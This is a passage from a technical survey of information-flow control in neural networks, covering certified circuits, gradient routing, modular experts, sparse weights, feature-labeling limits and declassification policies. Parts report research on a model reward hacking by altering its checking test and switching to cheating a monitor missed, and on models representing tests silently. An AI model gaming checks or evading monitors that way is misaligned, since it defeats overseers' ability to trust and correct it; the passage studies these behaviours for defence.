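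These proofs cover every input, but they concern accuracy, not the influence of a feature. The two are partly related, because a model that is right on two inputs with the same correct answer gives the same top answer on both. The order of the four integers doesn't affect the correct answer, so order can change the model's top answer only if the model gets at least one ordering wrong. But the other probabilities may still change, and the bank can't use this argument because it has no formula for the correct loan decision.

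### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce a certain behavior. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify that the remaining components have little influence. They take a reference input and a continuous region of other inputs. A circuit is patching-robust if replacing the remaining components' values with those from any input in the region keeps the output on the reference input within δ of the original. Any two such replacements therefore give outputs within 2δ of each other, which is a tolerant form of noninterference for those components.

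To check this condition, Hadad and colleagues run one copy of the network on an input from the region and pass the values of its non-circuit components to a second copy, which reads the reference input. A verifier then bounds the change in output over the whole region. They applied this to small image classifiers. The components were single neurons for the digit dataset MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The middle columns give the share of circuits that met the condition when the search had tested only zero or average values.

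| Dataset | Zero patching | Mean patching | Certified search | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were about the same size as those found by the other searches, which took less than a second. Patching with a single value therefore often missed influence that appeared with other values in the region.

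Fixed replacement values can also hide components whose effects cancel. One of the paper's examples outputs ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*, with a separate component for each term. Setting both ReLU terms to zero doesn't change the output, but setting only one to zero does when *x* is positive. Hadad and colleagues prove that a certificate for a group of components also covers every smaller group within it if the certificate lets the circuit's own input vary within the region and covers every mixture of values that the components take there.

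In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. They repeatedly delete random examples, run the same search on the rest, and record how often it selects each component. If each example has a 90% chance of deletion and the search selects a component in more than 95% of runs, their formula guarantees that up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions in the original dataset won't change that decision. The guarantee is statistical, because they estimate the selection rates from samples. It doesn't bound the influence of the components left out, because a search can consistently miss a component that has influence.

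| Work | Models | What the certificate covers | Subject of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues | Networks with up to 50 neurons | All pairs that differ in a sensitive attribute, above a confidence threshold | An input attribute |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | A region around the tokens a head reads | A component's output along a direction |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, GPT-2 small and medium | Small neighborhoods of token embeddings | Attention within an input region |
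| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformers | All inputs | The whole model's accuracy |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Reference inputs, with patches from a continuous region | A group of components |
| Anani and colleagues | ResNet, ViT and GPT-2 small | Limited edits to a dataset | Membership of a circuit |

None of these certificates bounds the influence of an internal feature on a language model's output. The method of Hadad and colleagues could be adapted most directly. An engineer could rotate the residual stream's coordinates at one site so that the age direction becomes a single coordinate, and treat only that coordinate as outside the circuit. A successful check would prove tolerant coordinate-level noninterference for the chosen reference inputs and the values the coordinate takes in the region. The verifier would still have to compute useful bounds through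 every later attention layer, and the proof would not cover information about age in the other coordinates.

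## Training a model so that features stay separate

All these certificates apply to networks that were not trained to be easy to certify. Programming languages for information flow control instead build the restrictions into the language. In LLMbda, for example, every program satisfies noninterference because the language's rules block forbidden flows. A similar approach for neural networks is to restrict, during training, which data can change which weights, or which parts of the network can read from which others.

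### One expert per security domain

Suppose a company trains a code-completion model on all its repositories, but each employee may see only some of them. By prompting the model, an employee could extract code from the rest. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, apply noninterference to this problem, with the training data as the secret. They divide the training set *D* into domains, such as one per repository, and give each user an access policy *a*, which lists the domains that user may see. If M_D(*a*, *x*) is the output distribution on prompt *x* after training on *D*, the requirement is

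M_D(*a*, *x*) = M_D′(*a*, *x*)

for every prompt *x* and all training sets *D* and *D*′ that agree on the domains in *a*. Rewriting the forbidden repositories and training again would then change nothing that the user can observe.

Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained only on public data and freeze it. For each domain, they add a small set of extra layers, called an expert, and train it only on that domain's data. At run time, the system activates only a few permitted experts.

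The choice of experts could also leak. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models learn their router from all the training data, so forbidden data could affect which permitted experts it selects. This would be an implicit flow. Tiwari and colleagues therefore use a gate that works only with permitted domains:

1. A fixed public encoder turns the start of the user's text into a vector. It has already done the same for each domain's training text.
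2. The gate computes the similarity between the user's vector and the vector of each permitted domain. It adds a bonus for the domain's share of the permitted training data, because experts with more data tend to predict better.
3. The system runs the experts with the highest scores, three by default.
4. It averages their next-token distributions, weighting each expert by the probability it gave to the text so far.

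For example, if two experts assigned probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 to the text so far, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. If they then assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 to the next token, the combined probability is 0.5.

This procedure depends only on public data, permitted data and the prompt, so the guarantee is exact regardless of what the experts learned. But a faster gate for large numbers of domains seems to break the guarantee. It groups similar domains in advance, finds the group closest to the prompt, and selects experts only from that group. It computes each group's center from permitted domains, but forbidden domains still affect the grouping.

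Suppose three permitted domains lie at 0, 4 and 9 on a line, and the gate forms the two tightest groups. If a forbidden domain lies at 20, the permitted ones form a single group, and the gate can use all three experts for a prompt at 8. If the forbidden domain lies at 0, the groups are {0, 0, 4} and {9}, so the gate can use only one expert for the same prompt, and the forbidden data has changed the output.

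Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on 50 Reddit forums and 79 code repositories. With every Reddit domain permitted, the design reduced perplexity by 38% relative to the public model, while ordinary fine-tuning on all the data reduced it by 48%. With only one domain permitted, the reduction was 11.5%. On code, the design reduced perplexity by 44–62%, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75% for ordinary fine-tuning.

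The design added at most 1.9% to response time and 13% to the memory used on each graphics processor, but it ran the three experts on three processors at once. Merging the experts' weights into a single expert removes the need for three processors, but it reduced the improvement on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

The guarantee covers whole domains of training data, not individual facts or features. If someone copies secret code into a permitted repository, the model may reveal that code. No expert trains on two domains together, so the system can't learn anything that requires combining their data, beyond what it gains from averaging predictions. Separating the bank's training data by branch or region would not stop the model from inferring an applicant's age from the application.

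### Routing gradients to removable parameters

Training separate experts requires a label for every document. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, train one network on everything but control which parameters the labeled examples can change. In ordinary training, backpropagation computes how the loss depends on each parameter, and the optimizer adjusts them all. Gradient routing multiplies some of these derivatives by a mask that depends on the example. For an activation *h* and a mask *m* of zeros and ones, it computes

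*m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · stopgrad(*h*),

where stopgrad returns its input unchanged but passes no derivative back. The forward pass is therefore the same as before, but learning reaches only the parts where *m* is 1.

For example, suppose a model predicts (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*, both weights start at 0, and a flagged example has *x* = 1 and the correct answer 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 1/4, one ordinary step sets both weights to 0.5, so deleting *w*₁ afterwards leaves half of what the model learned. If a mask blocks the gradient to *w*₂, repeated steps bring *w*₁ toward 1 and leave *w*₂ at 0, so deleting *w*₁ removes everything the model learned from the example.

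If the same example now appears without a label, it changes neither weight, because the prediction is already correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is the main advantage over filtering the data, which can remove only labeled examples.

But masking doesn't give noninterference over the training data. Suppose the next example is an ordinary one, with *x* = 1 and correct answer 3, and is allowed to update both weights. After the flagged training, the model predicts 1, and one step raises *w*₂ to 1. Without the flagged training, it would have predicted 0, and the step would have raised *w*₂ to 1.5. The final model still depends on the flagged example after *w*₁ is removed, even though no flagged gradient reached *w*₂, because the flagged training changed the prediction error on ordinary data.

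In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and reserved one coordinate of its residual stream for "California". Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients to every coordinate except the first in layers 6 to 18. After training, that coordinate aligned most closely with the output vector for "California", followed by those for related tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", for which they had not blocked any gradients. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California. This shows that the coordinate influences the output, but the other coordinates may also hold information about California.

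In a larger test, the researchers routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons worsened predictions on ordinary web text at least as much as on virology text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text to repair the damage, and on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. Loss remained 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above on web text, so the removal was selective only after the repair.

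### Later versions of gradient routing

The original masks act on activations, so some weights outside the reserved region can still learn from flagged data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead mask the gradients of the parameters themselves, a method they call selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treat three kinds of data differently:

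| Training data | Reserved parameters in the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as flagged | Active | Reserved only |
| Labeled as ordinary | Set to zero | All others |
| Unlabeled | Active | All |

Setting the reserved parameters to zero on ordinary data closes the indirect route through the prediction error. The route stays open on unlabeled data, which made up 90% of the data outside the flagged topic in the paper's larger experiment.

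To measure leakage, the researchers trained small models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the flagged content. They left some Spanish stories unlabeled, deleted the reserved parameters after training, and measured how well the model still predicted Spanish. They then calculated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to predict it equally well. In one case, 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The leakage rate is an average that depends on what the model learned, and it is measured through prediction loss. The Spanish data also updated the shared token embeddings.

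The larger experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model, the same amount as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. After RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model, relearning took 13 million tokens. The masking required about 5–6% more compute.

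In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add one removable module per domain, so that a single training run can serve users with different permissions. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its domain. They deliberately left the isolation incomplete. In their experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code, each batch from these domains had a 50% chance of also updating the shared parameters. More of these updates make the model better at a domain when its module is present, but also leave it with more of that ability after the module is deleted.

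The ability that remains after deletion is measured as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. When only half the data had labels, this fraction was 0.60 for the deleted domains, compared with 0.85 after filtering. Dividing the parameters cannot remove an ability that the permitted data also teaches. In a separate test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on one story topic still scored 0.65 on it, because most of what it needed was general English.

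Shared parameters can make the method fail completely. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) trains a shared core and a removable branch for image retrieval. When the data to be forgotten also updated the core, the core alone scored 85.1 on retrieval, close to the 88.0 of a model that had forgotten nothing. The core had learned the same material as the branch, so removing the branch was useless. Keeping that data out of the core lowered the core's score by 10.7 points.

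In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to behavior instead of knowledge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by altering the test that checked its answer. A monitor recognized only one kind of cheating. When they penalized the cheating it caught, the model switched to another kind in about 26% of attempts. When they instead let flagged attempts update only a removable adapter, deleting the adapter reduced all cheating to nearly zero.

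It is still unclear how much of this success comes from absorption. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved parameters, but Ward and colleagues didn't find as clear a division in their small exploratory experiments. In the arithmetic task, another possible explanation is that once the first kind of cheating earned full reward, training put less pressure on the model to learn the second.

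For the bank, the main difficulty is labeling the training examples. Gradient routing needs examples that mostly involve the unwanted knowledge or behavior, such as virology papers. But nearly every loan application involves age, and the same words often indicate both age and legitimate facts such as work experience.

### Leaving most connections out

Taint labels spread so widely in an ordinary transformer partly because almost every weight is nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each optimizer step, the training procedure keeps only the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

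A zero weight guarantees that nothing passes through that connection, whatever the input. Other paths to the output may still be open, and the remaining graph may be too large to check for them.

Training can keep features separate for single tasks. The models read Python code, and one task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Across 20 tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

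Containment also depends on the connections that a task doesn't use. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six components have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Even a sparse graph spreads labels quickly with depth. If every node fed three others, with no overlap, a label could reach 6,561 nodes in eight steps. Softmax and any normalization still spread labels, whatever the weights are.

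Naming the nodes is a separate problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, collected the text where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for recognizing such text. They then tested the rule on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most one quarter.

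Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no rule that passes reliably. An engineer can therefore know exactly which nodes a coordinate reaches without knowing which coordinates represent age.

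Gao and colleagues also found that some concepts remain spread over several nodes, especially in harder tasks. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, but a zero weight in the sparse model doesn't guarantee anything about the ordinary model it imitates.

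### Reserved coordinates that did not stay inert

Another option is to give the flagged feature its own coordinates in an ordinary transformer. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) tried this with Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 coordinates in its residual stream as flags for five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should be high when the model needs the feature to write its reply and zero otherwise.

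"Containing Unwanted Features Inside Transformers" describes a model trained in two stages on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text with known features. In the first stage, the correct flags for these features were written into the residual stream at every layer while the model learned to predict the text. In the second, the model had to write the flags itself, with an added penalty for the squared difference between its values and the correct ones. The penalty trains the model only to write the flags, so the model could in principle have ignored them and used its other 3,056 coordinates to generate text.

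The model used the flags instead. It wrote about a dog learning to code when asked for a funny story with the programming, animals and dogs flags forced on. It talked about cooking when asked for its favorite animal with the animals flag forced off and the food flag forced on. These sample replies don't establish a success rate, but they are enough to refute coordinate-level noninterference.

The model also came to represent the features less clearly in its unreserved coordinates. Ye and Cui compared linear probes on all coordinates of the original model with probes on only the unreserved coordinates of the trained one, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 71.9%. Accuracy for finance, a feature without a flag, fell by only 1.6 points. They conclude that training gradually removes redundant copies of a feature that is reliably available in one place. Much of the information remained, however,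 and the probe for programming still reached 93.2%. Reserving 16 coordinates barely affected prediction, raising perplexity from 11.04 to 11.16, while reserving 128 raised it to 12.22.

Ye and Cui present the model's reliance on the flags as a surprise, but the first stage practically teaches it. Correct flags help predict the text, and nothing stops later layers from reading them. Suppose a later layer predicts a quantity *t* by multiplying the flag *f* by a weight *r* that starts at zero. The derivative of the average squared error with respect to *r* is then

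−2 · E[*t* · *f*].

This is zero only if *t* · *f* averages to zero. Otherwise, training moves *r* away from zero and the layer starts to use the flag. So a coordinate stays inert during ordinary training only if it doesn't help prediction, and a flag for a meaningful feature almost always helps.

Blocking gradients through the flag with a stop-gradient would not isolate it either. Later layers could no longer change how earlier layers write the flag, but they would still receive its value and could learn to read it.

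To isolate the coordinate exactly, an engineer has to hold all weights applied to it at zero, including those in the final output matrix, and leave it out of the normalization divisor. Nothing else in the network can then depend on it. The proof is by induction over the layers, as for an attention mask. Gao and colleagues' method of resetting weights after each optimizer step could keep the weights applied to the coordinate at zero throughout training.

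A coordinate that no layer can read would satisfy coordinate-level noninterference for every input, but it wouldn't keep the concept contained. In Ye and Cui's experiment, the model could give up other copies of a feature because it could use the flag in their place. A flag that no layer can read can't replace those copies. If a bank reserved an unreadable coordinate for age, its model would probably mark each applicant's age there and still use its other representations of age to write the decision.

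## Why internal features are harder to label than program variables

A reserved coordinate is the closest thing in a transformer to a program variable, because the designer decides beforehand what it should hold. In an ordinary model, someone has to find the features after training. Denning and Denning's certifier relies on the assumptions that *x* is the same variable throughout the program, that assigning to *x* doesn't change *y*, and that the programmer has already marked the secret variables. Any of these assumptions may fail for a feature.

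### Overlapping directions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm to prediction if most features are absent from most texts, because overlapping features are then rarely active together. But it makes labels less precise. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) points out that a single neuron can respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns, so a label on that neuron covers all of them.

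Suppose *u* is the direction for age and *w* the direction for work experience. Both have length one, and their inner product is 0.3. Projecting out *u* turns *w* into *w* − 0.3*u*, whose squared length is

1 − 2(0.3)² + (0.3)² = 0.91.

Removing age therefore reduces the squared length of work experience by 9%. The losses add up when the bank removes several features. Removing ten directions at right angles to one another, each with an inner product of 0.3 with *w*, would reduce the squared length by 90%.

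Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016, so removing one removes roughly 0.02% of the other's squared length. Learned directions can overlap much more, as with the backdoor direction whose removal also weakened refusals.

A neuron can respond to several things without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations: features at right angles that don't line up with the neurons, features encoded nonlinearly, and combinations that the network represents without separate features. In the first case, rotating the coordinates gives each feature its own axis, and an engineer can remove one feature without changing the others. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more features than dimensions, and *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles.

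### Latents that change with the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping features, but the list they produce depends on the size and sparsity that the researcher chooses. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examined this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The researchers trained probes to identify a word's first letter from only *k* latents. When they raised *k* from 1 to 2, accuracy hardly changed for N but jumped for L, which showed that the L feature had split across at least two latents. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders.

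Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific latent also encodes part of a general feature, so that the general feature's own latent doesn't activate on cases it should cover. Suppose every retired applicant is old, and the directions for "old" and "retired" are at right angles. An autoencoder can represent a retired applicant with both latents, each at strength 1. It can also add the "old" direction to the "retired" latent, which then points halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second uses one latent instead of two and has a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2, so training for sparsity favors it.

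The "old" latent now responds to old people who still work and stays at zero for retired ones. If the bank clamps it to zero, nothing changes for retired applicants, and their age still reaches the output through the "retired" latent. A larger dictionary doesn't solve this, since wider and sparser autoencoders had higher absorption rates.

Two dictionaries can also disagree even when both rebuild every activation perfectly. For example, a dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation (2, 1) with strengths 2 and 1, while a dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuilds it with strengths 1 and 1. If both dictionaries label (1, 0) "age", the same applicant has an age strength of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Setting that strength to zero leaves (0, 1) in the first and (1, 1) in the second.

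Sparsity doesn't settle which decomposition to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. An engineer can therefore label either neurons or autoencoder features, and a label from one set may have no exact counterpart in the other.

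### Labels that come from a detector

When a programmer declares a variable secret, it is clear which variable the declaration covers. With a feature, a detector has to identify where it is present, and any guarantee covers only what the detector flags. If the detector misses 2% of the applications that reveal age, age remains uncontained in those applications, even if containment works perfectly in the other 98%. Turning containment on only when the detector flags the feature can also create an implicit flow, as the mask for applicants over 60 did.

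Miss rates have been measured for NeuroTaint and Sightline, but both label text. Miss rates are harder to measure when labeling internal features because nobody has a complete list of what a model represents.

Some recent detectors describe activations in plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction match the original, so nobody has to choose features in advance. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as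 a test but its output didn't mention this.

This training rewards a description for how well the activation can be reconstructed from it, and a false description can still score well. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* quotes the researchers' own warning that descriptions can contain "verifiably false" claims about what the model has read. In the post's test on new data, Anthropic's public checkpoints explained 71.2% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance has no description, much like the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder.

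More training does not reliably help:

- Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior but also included more unsupported details. A new training method, which models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, kept the gains and slowed the growth of these errors.
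- Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose a silent fabrication. Every test improved early in training, but longer training could worsen performance on some of them.

A detector's false alarms matter as well as its misses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction score doesn't establish that a monitor can distinguish a true account of the model's processing from a false one. Suppose a feature occurs in one application in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 applications, it catches 99 of the 100 real cases and raises 999 false alarms.

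A feature that developers miss can also appear to have been removed. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods lowered test scores but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Shone and Dunlap also tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

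Companies nevertheless find internal detectors useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, because the outputs and written reasoning of more capable models may reveal less about how they work out an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026), about monitoring techniques in general, that many are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

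A complete inventory of features is unlikely soon. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term effort to explain models fully. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### Matching a network to any algorithm

Suppose the bank finds a site where swapping part of the activation between old and young applicants changes the decision as expected. This result may provide no evidence that the model stores age there, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows.

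Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a simple algorithm with named variables. Researchers look for an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts a layer's activation vector into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. They replace one variable's coordinates with those from another input, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search usually restricts φ to rotations and similar linear maps.

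If φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
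- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second condition is injectivity, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. Injectivity means an activation identifies its input, so φ can work like a lookup table.

A tiny network illustrates the problem. Its input *a* is 1 for old applicants and 0 for young ones, and its input *b* is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The network stores (*a*, *b*) and outputs *b*, so it doesn't use age to compute its answer. A different algorithm gives the same answers but does use age. It first records whether *a* and *b* differ, then combines that record with *a* to recover *b*.

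| Network's activation (*a*, *b*) | Coordinates after φ (differ?, *a*) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

A young applicant with a high income has coordinates (1, 0) after φ. Replacing the age coordinate with an old applicant's gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ turns into the activation (1, 0). The output falls from 1 to 0, as the second algorithm predicts. But the edit has also changed the income, so the test does not show that the network uses age, even though it seems to. No linear map can make this conversion.

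The opposite error, missing a real influence, is worse for containment. A network that outputs age can match an algorithm that copies age into a variable, never uses that variable, and takes its answer directly from the input. Swapping the unused variable would not change the output, so the bank could wrongly conclude that age has no influence.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The algorithm could also be aligned to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately after training than before.

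The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues compare the result to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Researchers can therefore require a map to work on new material, and can run the same search on an untrained network for comparison. But new sentences alone are too easy a test, because maps for untrained models passed when the sentences used names the maps had been trained on.

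Researchers can also allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. Linear maps will also miss features that the model encodes nonlinearly, and patching along a single direction can open a path that the model doesn't normally use. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

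A proof that overwriting a fixed coordinate never changes the output still holds, whatever the coordinate is called. But a claim that age has no influence needs separate evidence that the coordinate represents age, and the theorem shows that successful swaps through a flexible map don't provide it.

### Flows that a safe model needs

Even with a perfect detector, an operator would have to decide which flows to forbid. Concept-level noninterference for explosives requires a model to give the same output to any two requests that differ only in whether they concern explosives. A model that refuses to explain how to make explosives but answers otherwise identical requests violates this requirement. Private facts raise the same problem, because a useful warning often depends on them.

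A pharmacy's chat assistant should warn pregnant customers about isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, but pregnancy should not influence anything else it writes. The pharmacy can try to write this exception using the four dimensions of declassification.

**What.** Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy called delimited release. The programmer lists expressions that the program may reveal, and two runs must look the same to an observer if they have the same public inputs and the same values of those expressions. Let *e* be 1 if the customer is pregnant and has asked about a medicine on a fixed list, and 0 otherwise. The policy is then

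M(*x*) = M(*x*′)

for all conversations *x* and *x*′ that differ only in facts about pregnancy and have the same *e*. For a question about bandages, *e* is always 0, so pregnancy can't affect the reply. For isotretinoin, *e* depends on whether the customer is pregnant, so the reply may change. But it can't depend on the due date, which does not affect *e*.

The policy so far doesn't limit where or how the assistant uses *e*, so a reply about isotretinoin could include an advertisement for strollers. Sabelfeld and Sands would count this as a failure of non-occlusion, the principle that a permitted release must not hide another leak, and they note that delimited release doesn't guarantee it. The pharmacy could divide the reply into a warning and a main text, and let *e* affect only the warning. A separate check would read the conversation and print a fixed warning, while a masked model wrote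 the main text without access to the passages about pregnancy. *Controlling the what and where of declassification in language-based security* (Mantel, 2007) also addresses both what information is released and where.

A policy should not define "where" as a coordinate inside the model. Sabelfeld and Sands also propose the principle of semantic consistency, under which replacing part of a program with an equivalent part, where neither releases anything, should not change whether the program is secure. An engineer can rotate a network's internal coordinates without changing any output, so a policy that names coordinate 17 could give different results for the same behavior. Defining "where" as the boundary between the warning and the main text avoids this problem.

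A partner who shares the customer's account could ask about isotretinoin and learn of the pregnancy from the warning. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a condition called robust declassification, which rules this out by requiring that an active attacker learn no more than a passive one. The partner learns of the pregnancy by choosing the question, while someone who only reads a conversation about bandages learns nothing. The pharmacy would have to restrict who can trigger the warning, as well as who can edit the list of medicines.

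**When.** A time limit can be defined by other events. For example, the assistant may release *e* only after a question about a listed medicine, and must delete it when the session ends. Sabelfeld and Sands also classify limits on the probability of a leak under this dimension, though they call that choice arguable.

| Dimension | Parts with an exact definition | Parts that need a judgment about meaning |
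|---|---|---|
| What | The list of medicines, and equal replies whenever *e* is equal | Whether the conversation implies that the customer is pregnant |
| Where | The boundary of the warning, and the mask for the main text | Which passages to mask |
| Who | Which accounts and text sources have which rights | Whether the customer is asking for themselves or for someone else |
| When | The order of events, and deletion at the end of the session | Whether "something for my skin" is a question about a listed medicine |

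The sentence "I'm due in March" may refer to a baby or a dental appointment, and no rule about token positions can distinguish the two. If the software misclassifies it, the assistant can follow the formal policy exactly and still fail to warn a pregnant customer.

Rules over internal features also depend on imperfect detectors. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects small concepts in activations, such as "create content" and "personal information", and combines them into logical rules for threats such as phishing. Anyone can check the logic of such a rule, but the detectors can still give it wrong inputs. If a rule requires two concepts and each detector independently catches 95% of cases, the rule catches only about 90%.
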